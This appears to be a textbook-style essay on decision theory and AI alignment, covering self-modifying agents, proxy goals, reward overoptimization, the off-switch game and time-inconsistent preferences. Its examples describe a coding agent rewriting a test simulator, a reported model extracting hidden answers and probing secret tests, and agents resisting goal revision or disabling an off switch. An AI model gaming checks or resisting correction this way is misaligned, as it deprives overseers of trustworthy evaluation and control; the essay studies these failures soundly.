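They acknowledge that these agents are very simple and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, far too many for anyone to search. The designer is bounded too and has to decide how long to look for a better program, so the regress hasn't entirely gone away. But the designer only has to search once and may use the program millions of times, which makes a long search easier to justify than long deliberation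 over one decision.

Bounded optimality preserves a version of the guarantee. No program that the machine can run has higher expected utility than the one it is running, as judged by the designer's probabilities and utility function. But this does not guarantee that each choice is the best one. If the doctor's best method is to use the tables, she will sometimes prescribe a medicine that the full calculation would have ranked below another.

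### How small errors can grow

Bounded agents run a greater risk when they can rewrite themselves. An ideal maximiser that foresees how its changes will affect its behaviour, and judges them by its present utility function, won't adopt a worse policy. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an almost ideal maximiser may be much less safe than an ideal one.

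They use Everitt and colleagues' model, in which the agent can select a new policy at each step. Its utility is at most 1 per step, so with a discount factor of $\gamma$ its total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. An *$\epsilon$-optimiser* is an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. If the agent meets this condition at the start, Theorem 7 limits how much expected utility it can be losing from step $t$ onwards, compared with using its original policy from that point. The limit is

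$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The proof relies on discounting, which makes a loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards count as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent's total loss as judged at step 1 is at most $\epsilon$, so $\delta$ can't exceed $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The agent also can't lose more than the maximum it could get.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent can get at most 10 from any step onwards. The bound starts at 0.001 and grows by about 11% per step.

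| Step | Largest possible expected loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 75 | 2.4 |
| 89 and later | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does lose this much. It has two actions, one that always gives utility 1 and one that always gives 0. With the numbers above, the agent takes the good action for 88 steps, replacing its policy with a new one each time, and then takes the bad action forever. Judged from step 1, the utility it gives up after step 88 is worth $0.9^{88} \times 10$, or about 0.00094. That is within its tolerance of 0.001, so it qualifies as an $\epsilon$-optimiser. But judged from step 89, it gets 0 out of a possible 10.

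Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With the same $\epsilon$, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 12 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but not until about step 1,147 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

By the standard the agent started with, it has lost almost nothing. Tětek and colleagues agree that the loss needn't worry anyone who really cares so little about the distant future. But designers may include a discount factor only because long-run planning is too hard to compute. They would then have built an agent that gives almost no weight to its own eventual collapse.

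The bound is also an average over the histories the agent might experience, so it allows large losses in unlikely ones. Suppose the agent adopts a successor that will act well unless it makes a certain observation at step 1, in which case it will get nothing from step 2 onwards. If the chance of the observation is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss at step 1 is only 0.0009, which is again within the tolerance.

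### Why errors of knowledge don't grow

Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information. If the agent's utility function is off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the agent loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, measured by the correct utility function. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 0.02, however many times the agent modifies itself.

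In the worst case, one action is worth 1 and the other 0.998, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.999 to both. The agent is indifferent, so it may always choose the worse action and lose 0.002 per step. The discounted losses sum to 0.02.

The loss from errors in the agent's beliefs also has a bound that doesn't grow with $t$. If the probability the agent gives to any set of next observations is off by at most 0.001, it can lose up to about 0.18. This bound is larger than the one for errors in utilities because small errors about each step can add up to a large error about the distant future.

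An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still compares its possible successors perfectly by that function. It won't adopt one that scores worse, so its error stays the same size. But an agent that optimises imperfectly can make a mistake when choosing its successor, and nothing requires the successor's errors to be as small. The 0.001 limit applies only to the first policy, judged at the start. Later policies can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the damage is far enough in the future or unlikely enough.

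A program that never rewrites itself could also be set to work well for 88 steps and then fail. Tětek and colleagues contrast self-modifying agents with fixed agents that stay within $\epsilon$ of the best in every situation. So self-modification itself matters less here than whether anything keeps the agent's later errors small. They also show that wherever the original policy is still within $\epsilon$ of the best, going back to it can't lose more than $\epsilon$ and may gain much more, which is a good reason to keep a copy of it.

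Errors of knowledge are not always harmless either. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It can have full utility for seven steps and none afterwards, or none for seven steps and full utility from then on. With its own discount factor, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct one, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. The loss has a fixed limit, but here that limit is about 87 out of a possible 100.

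These are all worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that every such agent will perform this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human steps in to correct it. They also put a hard limit on the size of its errors, and an agent whose errors were random and mostly tiny might behave differently. An agent that knew it made mistakes might be more reluctant to modify itself, though its reasoning about that would be subject to the same errors. The agent that collapses at step 89 is a contrived example. It shows that an agent can be very nearly optimal at the start and still act badly later, but not how likely such a collapse is.

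### Do AI systems make the same mistake each time?

Whether the mistakes of real AI systems are random or consistent is partly an empirical question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested it by giving models the same tasks many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer to a sum is 6. A program that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 1, all from bias. A program that answers 5 half the time and 7 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, so it is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this split that works with probabilities.

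The experiments covered Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software and answering questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

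Harder questions take longer, which could explain this result, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but about the same accuracy. This is better evidence that the length of the reasoning itself matters, but it isn't conclusive, since the reasoning may run longer because it has already become confused.

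Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their incoherence, the share of their error due to variance, fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Variance itself could still fall while its share rose, because bias fell faster, so higher incoherence doesn't mean that the larger models were more erratic overall.

Hägele and colleagues trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function step by step. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The models seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. This is a toy problem, but the result fits a bounded agent with the right goal and unreliable calculations.

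In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. This is weak evidence about AI, because the survey measured impressions, and people may notice more inconsistency in things that do more.

Random errors are easier to correct than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts while the bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again. Raising models' reasoning budgets also reduced incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

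Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but their measurements only partly support this. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may differ. Bias in this sense also includes any repeated mistake, such as misremembering a fact, so it doesn't measure how often a model pursues a wrong goal. A model might also give varied answers to test questions but still pursue a goal consistently during a long task.

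The choice of tasks also matters, because nearly all of them had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models had learned to aim for something close to what the tests required. They expect bias to dominate as a model improves if its designers trained it on a badly specified objective. Greater ability would reduce the model's random errors and its departures from the training objective, but would not correct the objective.

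## What if the agent's goal is not the one its designers meant?

An agent that calculates perfectly still maximises the utility function $U$ its designers gave it, which may differ from the function $V$ they meant. $U$ is then a *proxy goal*, and the guarantee applies only to $U$.

Suppose a hospital builds an agent to choose between the two medicines from the earlier example. The hospital wants patients to be healthy, but it gives the agent a symptom score to maximise, because symptoms are easier to measure. The score matches the original table. Medicine 2 relieves symptoms but has harmful side effects that the score does not include. As before, the patient has illness 1 with probability 0.4 and illness 2 with probability 0.6.

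| | $U$ (symptoms): illness 1, illness 2 | Expected $U$ | $V$ (health): illness 1, illness 2 | Expected $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9, 3 | 5.4 | 8, 3 | 5 |
| Medicine 2 | 0, 10 | 6 | −6, 4 | 0 |
| No treatment | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |

The agent takes medicine 2, which is the best option by $U$ and the worst by $V$. This serves $U$, the agent's own goal, and defeats $V$, so the agent has not undermined itself. The hospital may not have undermined itself either. If it had foreseen the agent's choice, switching the agent on would have been worth 0 to it, and leaving the patient alone 3. But if it expected the agent to choose medicine 1, switching the agent on looked better.

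*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the *baseline value* as the value reached without any agent, and counts performance below it as detrimental. The baseline here is 3. This agent does harm, whereas one that took medicine 1 would be beneficial even if a better treatment existed.

Marklund and colleagues also distinguish a misaligned agent from a malicious one, which would try to make $V$ as low as possible. Both would choose medicine 2 here. But if medicine 2 scored only 8 for symptoms in illness 2, its expected $U$ would fall to 4.8 and the hospital's agent would switch to medicine 1, while a malicious agent would still choose medicine 2.

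### The unforeseen maximum

Designers usually check a goal against the options they can think of. An *unforeseen maximum* is an option they didn't think of, which $U$ ranks highest and $V$ ranks low. In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses, and he expected this goal to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied that the AI would score higher on this goal by building devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and later reveal the keys. Each stream would look random until the key arrived, and then it would compress to almost nothing.

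The more options an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a bad one that the proxy scores highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator produces a good answer 49% of the time (true value $V = 0.9$), a mediocre one 49% of the time ($V = 0.6$) and a bad one 2% of the time ($V = 0.4$). The proxy $U$ gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, ranking the bad answer highest because it has a superficial feature that the proxy rewards. In the generator's ordinary output, $U$ and $V$ have a correlation of about 0.88, so anyone checking a sample would think the proxy was good.

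Now suppose the agent draws several answers and picks the one with the highest $U$.

| Answers drawn | Chance of picking the bad answer | Average $U$ | Average $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

At first the extra draws help, because they replace mediocre answers with good ones. After about four draws, drawing more mainly turns up the bad answer. An ideal maximiser of $U$ that could choose freely would give the bad answer every time.

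Not every error in the goal makes stronger optimisation harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if $U = V + c$ for some constant $c$, the proxy $U$ gives the wrong values but still ranks every option correctly. The harm depends on whether $U$ is most wrong about the options it ranks highest.

### When does V fall without limit?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent whose utility function $U$ depends on only some of the attributes of the world that its designers care about. The designers always want more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The agent changes the world gradually, and $U$ approaches the highest value it can reach.

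Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so $V$ is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which means $V$ is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. If $U$ is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, the agent raises each of these to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at 0, which makes $V$ about 14.1.

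By Theorem 1, if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from $U$ will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could give up a little of a missing attribute to get more of one that $U$ includes. This needn't be a disaster. In the recommendation example, the minimum is 0 and the agent still achieves 70% of the best possible $V$.

For $V$ to fall without limit, two more conditions have to hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad by $V$, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Theorem 2 states that, given the first condition, for any given level, $V$ will end up below it if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if $V$ and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the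 gain in $V$ per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

A simple case with two attributes shows the effect. Let $x$ be revenue and $y$ well-being, with $x + y \le 10$, and let

$$V = (1 - 2^{-x}) + (1 - 2^{-y}).$$

The agent starts from $x = 0$ and $y = 10$, and its proxy is $U = x$.

| Revenue $x$ | Well-being $y$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
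| 12 | −2 | −2.0 |
| 15 | −5 | −30 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

The agent does a lot of good at first, which would encourage its designers. If well-being couldn't fall below 0, the agent would eventually return $V$ to its starting value. So we can't use the theorem to work out how bad a particular mis-stated goal will be unless we know how low the omitted attributes can go.

### How much would the designers have to specify?

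Goals can be wrong in ways other than leaving something out. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about $V$ a fixed goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They contrast two humanoid robots. One acts at random, so it falls over and does no harm. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, so it rearranges the world into something nobody wants. The second robot is more dangerous because it is more capable.

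Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

$$\text{bits of information about } V \text{ in } U \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right].$$

Here $v$ is the lowest safe level of $V$, and $\epsilon$ is roughly the level that the agent would reach by maximising an arbitrary goal. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried varies between outcomes, and $p$ is the highest such chance. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so $U$ has to identify about $1/p$ safe outcomes to be fairly sure of including one that the agent can reach.

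The bound is sometimes easy to meet. If $v$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than most photographs. It becomes hard to meet when $\epsilon$ or $p$ is far smaller. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome for a coding agent, meaning everything it will observe, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

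The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like this, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that grouping makes little difference, assuming that a whole group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That assumption is doubtful for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", which a capable agent could reach in almost any circumstances. For such groups $1/p$ is close to 1, and the bound may be small.

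In their example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its goal rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then rewrites the simulator so that the software keeps passing the tests. The designers can forbid this trick once they see it, but they can't list every such trick beforehand.

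One response is to limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by penalising it for departing from a harmless default behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designers can supply, some proxy combined with some limit does better than the default, as long as the possible defaults sometimes differ in value. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". In the table of drawn answers, limiting optimisation also helps: an agent that picks the best of four by $U$ serves $V$ better than one that picks the best of a hundred.

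### Measuring the gap

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how $V$ changes as a system optimises $U$ harder. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a language model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model scored answers to written instructions, and its scores served as $V$. They then trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. The smaller models' scores served as $U$.

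They optimised $U$ in two ways, by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. In both cases $U$ kept rising, while $V$ rose and then fell. When they picked the best of $n$, the gain in $V$ closely followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers differ from the system's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone by twice that distance. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

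Random error in the proxy makes an agent overrate the option it picks, but it can't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if $V$ and the errors are independent and normally distributed, average $V$ still rises with $U$, but by less. The fall suggests that the errors were distributed differently, or that the proxies were systematically wrong about the answers they scored highest. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits systems that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

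More data about $V$ helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy was tested on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. The highest gain in $V$ that a proxy could produce grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula using $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but that also implies slow growth. Aouad and colleagues conclude that designers should let a system move further from its usual behaviour only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

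In all these experiments, $V$ is a model's output (GPT-4's judgements in the 2024 study), so they don't show how far the same curves hold for human preferences. Legal questions with known answers give a more direct test. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 questions that the model hadn't trained on fell from 50% to 33%. In a test of 320 questions after the full training, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

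A proxy can also look better on ordinary tests but do worse under optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on reward models that reason before scoring. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when other models were trained against them.

### One set of results, three scores

Whether an agent has done well can depend entirely on which function we use to score it. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there are over 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take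 people a full day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to discover the secret tests. METR's estimate depends on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
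|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The model did the same things in every row. If $U$ rewards passing the tests and $V$ rewards solving the task within the rules, stealing the answer is a success by $U$ and a failure by $V$. The lowest figure doesn't necessarily measure what the model can do honestly, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks where its cheating was counted as a failure.

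METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. So the results don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol has a stable goal of passing tests, let alone that it maximises expected utility.

### An agent that is unsure what its designers want

Designers could correct $U$ as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough. At each stage, the designers put into $U$ the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes use. The agent then improves $V$ for a while, and the designers revise $U$ before $V$ stops improving. But an agent that maximises only its present $U$ usually has a reason to prevent the revision.

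The alternative is to have the agent maximise $V$ itself while being unsure what $V$ is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot has to learn this from what the human does, so it treats an instruction as evidence about $V$ rather than as a goal in itself.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a robot that a human can switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose medicine 1 isn't available and the hospital's agent is considering medicine 2. The agent has credence 0.8 that the patient wants what the symptom score measures and 0.2 that she wants health in the broader sense. Compared with no treatment, medicine 2 is worth 6 − 3 = 3 in the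 first case and 0 − 3 = −3 in the second.

| | She wants symptom relief (0.8) | She wants health (0.2) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give medicine 2 at once | 3 | −3 | 1.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and let her refuse | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |

If the human knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, the agent does best to let her decide. This is an application of Good's theorem, with her decision as the free information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never does worse by leaving her in control, and does strictly better if it thinks its action might be either good or bad for her. An agent certain that she wanted symptom relief would gain nothing by asking.

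People make mistakes, though. If the patient makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, regardless of what she wants, asking her is worth $2.4 - 3e$. The agent then asks only if it thinks $e$ is below 20%. If its credence that she wanted symptom relief were 0.99, it would ask only if it thought $e$ was below 1%. Sometimes an agent should overrule people. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

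An agent with no idea what people want would always ask before acting, but it couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it readier to defer but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds the same trade-off.

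The result also assumes that the agent can learn about $V$ only from the human's decision. If the agent could use the patient's medical records to learn what she wants, it might disable the switch, read the records and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the agent's model of its designers is wrong

Suppose the patient wants health, but the agent has never considered this. It is unsure only how much weight she gives to each symptom, and medicine 2 is worth taking on every weighting it considers. If she refuses, Bayes' rule can't raise its credence that she wants health above zero, so it concludes that she has made a mistake. If it expects such mistakes, it will give her the medicine without asking, believing this is worth 3 to her when it is really worth −3.

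This agent tries to maximise $V$ and never takes an option with lower expected $V$ by its own credences, so the guarantee holds. But the patient is no better off than she was with the agent that maximised symptom scores. Making the agent uncertain about its goal has replaced a mistake in the utility function with a possible mistake in the credences. This is still progress, because evidence can correct an agent's credences but not a fixed goal. However, evidence helps only if the agent initially gives the truth some probability and interprets people's behaviour roughly correctly.

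Smaller errors matter too. With the agent's original credences of 0.8 and 0.2, acting at once is worth 1.8 on average. If the agent wrongly thinks the patient makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, it will expect only 1.5 from asking her, so it will bypass her. If it trusts her completely when she really is wrong 30% of the time, it will ask her and get 1.5 on average, which is less than it would have got by acting at once.

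A more unusual proposal also relies on the agent's model of its designers. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, describes an agent that has a hidden goal and loses utility whenever it learns about it. The designers' corrections reveal information about the goal, so the agent tries to act in ways they won't need to correct. Garcia argues that this would keep the agent in line with the designers' intentions whatever the hidden goal was.

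The argument assumes that the agent expects its designers to notice bad behaviour. Suppose a harmful act scores 10 by the hidden goal, a harmless one scores 4, and being corrected lowers the agent's score by 20. The agent chooses the harmless act only if it thinks the chance of correction after the harmful one is above 30%. Garcia replies that the designers can always make the penalty large enough, unless the agent is certain that it can deceive them. But if the agent thinks the chance of correction is 1%, the penalty has to be above 600, and the designers have to set it without knowing how confident the agent will become. Garcia also concedes that the agent might find it easier to change what its designers want. He didn't test the design, because he thought no existing system modelled people well enough.

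## Why might another judge call the same choice worse?

The hospital and its agent disagreed about medicine 2 because they had different utility functions. Judges can also disagree because they have different credences, or because one of them is the agent itself on a later day. Every expected utility depends on someone's credences and someone's utility function at a particular time. One judge can therefore rank a choice best and another rank it worst, even if both calculate correctly.

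### An adviser with other beliefs

Suppose the patient still has credence 0.4 in illness 1, and an adviser who shares her utilities has credence 0.6. The adviser values medicine 1 at (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 3) = 6.6 and medicine 2 at 0.4 × 10 = 4, and calls her choice of medicine 2 a mistake. By her own credences, the medicines are worth 5.4 and 6, so following the adviser would be the mistake. If $p$ is a judge's credence in illness 1, medicine 1's advantage is

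$$9p + 3(1-p) - 10(1-p) = 16p - 7.$$

This is −0.6 for the patient and 2.6 for the adviser, and the preferred medicine changes at $p = 7/16$ (0.4375). Two people with credences of 0.1 and 0.4 therefore choose the same medicine despite disagreeing a lot about the illness, while two people with credences of 0.43 and 0.45 choose different medicines, though neither thinks the other's choice is much worse.

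The adviser's opinion is also evidence, and how far it should move the patient depends on what it is based on. If he has seen all her evidence and an X-ray as well, she should probably move to 0.6. If he is only repeating something she has already taken into account, she shouldn't move at all. In intermediate cases, she might take a weighted average of the two credences. If she gives his a weight of $w$, hers becomes $0.4 + 0.2w$, which is above 0.4375 when $w$ is above 0.1875. She should therefore switch to medicine 1 if she thinks his opinion deserves at least a fifth of the weight.

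Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting that person's estimates to be more accurate. They point out that simply adopting the expert's credence, a natural account of full deference, fails when experts are unsure whether they deserve deference.

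We can prefer someone's decisions to our own without sharing their credences. Suppose the patient expects her adviser, who hasn't examined her yet, to end up with credence 0.8 or 0.1 in illness 1. She thinks he is overconfident, and that the real chance of illness 1 is 0.7 when he says 0.8, and 0.2 when he says 0.1. Her own credence of 0.4 then implies a 40% chance that he will say 0.8. If she lets him choose, she has a 40% chance of getting medicine 1 when it is worth 7.2, and a 60% chance of getting medicine 2 when it is worth 8. That averages 7.68, compared with 6 if she chooses now.

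But she shouldn't let him make every decision. If an operation were worth having only when the chance of illness 1 is above 75%, he would order it once he was 80% sure, when she would think the chance was only 70%. So she doesn't fully defer to him by Dorst and colleagues' standard. Overconfidence doesn't always rule out full deference, though. *Local Trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75% sure, but it is still better to let her decide, whatever the payoffs. Someone who delegates accepts all of Alice's decisions together, so her good ones can make up for the others.

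When the patient defers, she does so because letting the adviser choose has higher expected utility by her own credences. When she refuses, she thinks his choice would be worse. Either way, her decision doesn't undermine her own goals in expectation.

### What ought she to do?

Suppose the patient misread a leaflet, and her evidence really supports the adviser's 0.6. Suppose also that she in fact has illness 2.

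| Standard | Probability of illness 1 | Better medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Her own credences | 0.4 | Medicine 2 |
| What her evidence supports | 0.6 | Medicine 1 |
| The facts | 0 | Medicine 2 |

The guarantee is only about her own credences, however unreasonable they are.

Philosophers often distinguish an *objective* "ought" from a *subjective* one. According to the blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), an agent objectively ought to make the best decision, the one an ideal observer would advise and hope for. She subjectively ought to make the most sensible decision given the available evidence, and if she doesn't, she has failed internally in some way. On this view, the patient did what she objectively ought to do, but only by luck.

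Kiesewetter, in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, doesn't think the distinction settles the matter. He grants that we can usefully say what a doctor ought to do relative to her perspective and relative to all the facts. But a doctor with a patient in front of her simply asks "What ought I to do?", and Kiesewetter thinks there is a real dispute about which of these two senses of "ought" answers her question.

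The subjective answer seems better for somebody who has to choose. Spencer (2021), in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, describes a powerful intuition that objective "oughts" have more authority, as long as we know them. Yet if the patient learned for certain which illness she had, her credence would go to 0 or 1 and the two "oughts" would recommend the same medicine. They differ only when she is less well informed, like the miners' rescuers, and then the correct advice to "take whichever medicine cures you" doesn't help her choose.

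### A later self

Evidence could bring the patient and her adviser to agree, but an agent can disagree with its later self even if it knows everything. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether someone who chooses the best plan for spending a fixed stock of wealth over time would keep to it if he could reconsider it later and nothing unexpected had happened. He generally wouldn't if he gives less weight to things because they are further away. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September. If someone gives it special weight because that day is his birthday, the weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if he discounts it because it is months away, its weight grows.

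Suppose an agent gives full weight to utility today and half weight to utility on any later day. It can do a task that lowers its utility by 6 tomorrow and raises it by 8 the day after.

| Day of judgement | Cost | Return | Value of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −6 / 2 = −3 | 8 / 2 = 4 | +1 |
| Tomorrow | −6 | 8 / 2 = 4 | −2 |

Today the agent wants to do the task tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, it refuses, although it has learned nothing new.

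The agent follows the same rule on both days, but its utility function changes, because a utility function assigns numbers to complete outcomes and the rule gives the same outcome different numbers on different days. Doing the task and collecting the return has utility +1 by today's function and −2 by tomorrow's, while doing nothing has utility 0 by both, so the two functions rank these outcomes in opposite orders. Strotz writes that such a man is "a different person with a new discount function". Each day the agent takes the option that is best by that day's function, so it is never self-undermining in expectation. The result about keeping to plans doesn't apply, because it assumed one utility function throughout.

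Discounting doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the agent multiplies utilities by 0.9 for each day of delay. The task is then worth −5.4 + 6.48 = 1.08 today and −6 + 7.2 = 1.2 tomorrow. Each passing day divides every future value by 0.9, which leaves their order unchanged. Strotz proves that if an agent adds up utilities over time and weights them by how far away they are, only a constant rate of discounting ensures that it will keep endorsing its plans. The self-modifying agents with a discount factor of $\gamma$ discounted at a constant rate, so they didn't have this problem.

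### Binding oneself and planning around oneself

Strotz describes two things an agent can do if it foresees tomorrow's refusal, one of which is to bind itself. It could give a friend a deposit that the friend will keep if the task isn't done. Since the task is worth −2 tomorrow, the agent will do it to avoid losing a deposit worth more than 2 that day, and it will get the deposit back. The agent would give up anything worth less than 1 today to set this up, even though tomorrow it would give up almost 2 to escape. Strotz thought we should expect this regret, because nobody needs to bind a later self that agrees with them. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

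Binding makes the agent carry out the plan that today's utility function ranks highest. Ulysses could justify the ropes because he expected to believe something false about the rocks later. The present-biased agent can't justify binding this way, because tomorrow it will be right about every fact and will just care more about that day's effort than it does today.

The other strategy, *consistent planning*, is to choose the best plan that the agent will actually carry out. Suppose it can sign up today for either the task above or a smaller one with a payoff of −1 tomorrow and 2.5 the day after. Today the smaller task is worth 0.75 and the larger one is worth 1. But tomorrow the smaller task will still be worth 0.25, so the agent will do it. An agent that predicts its own behaviour correctly therefore signs up for the smaller task, while a naive agent signs up for the larger one and then does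 neither.

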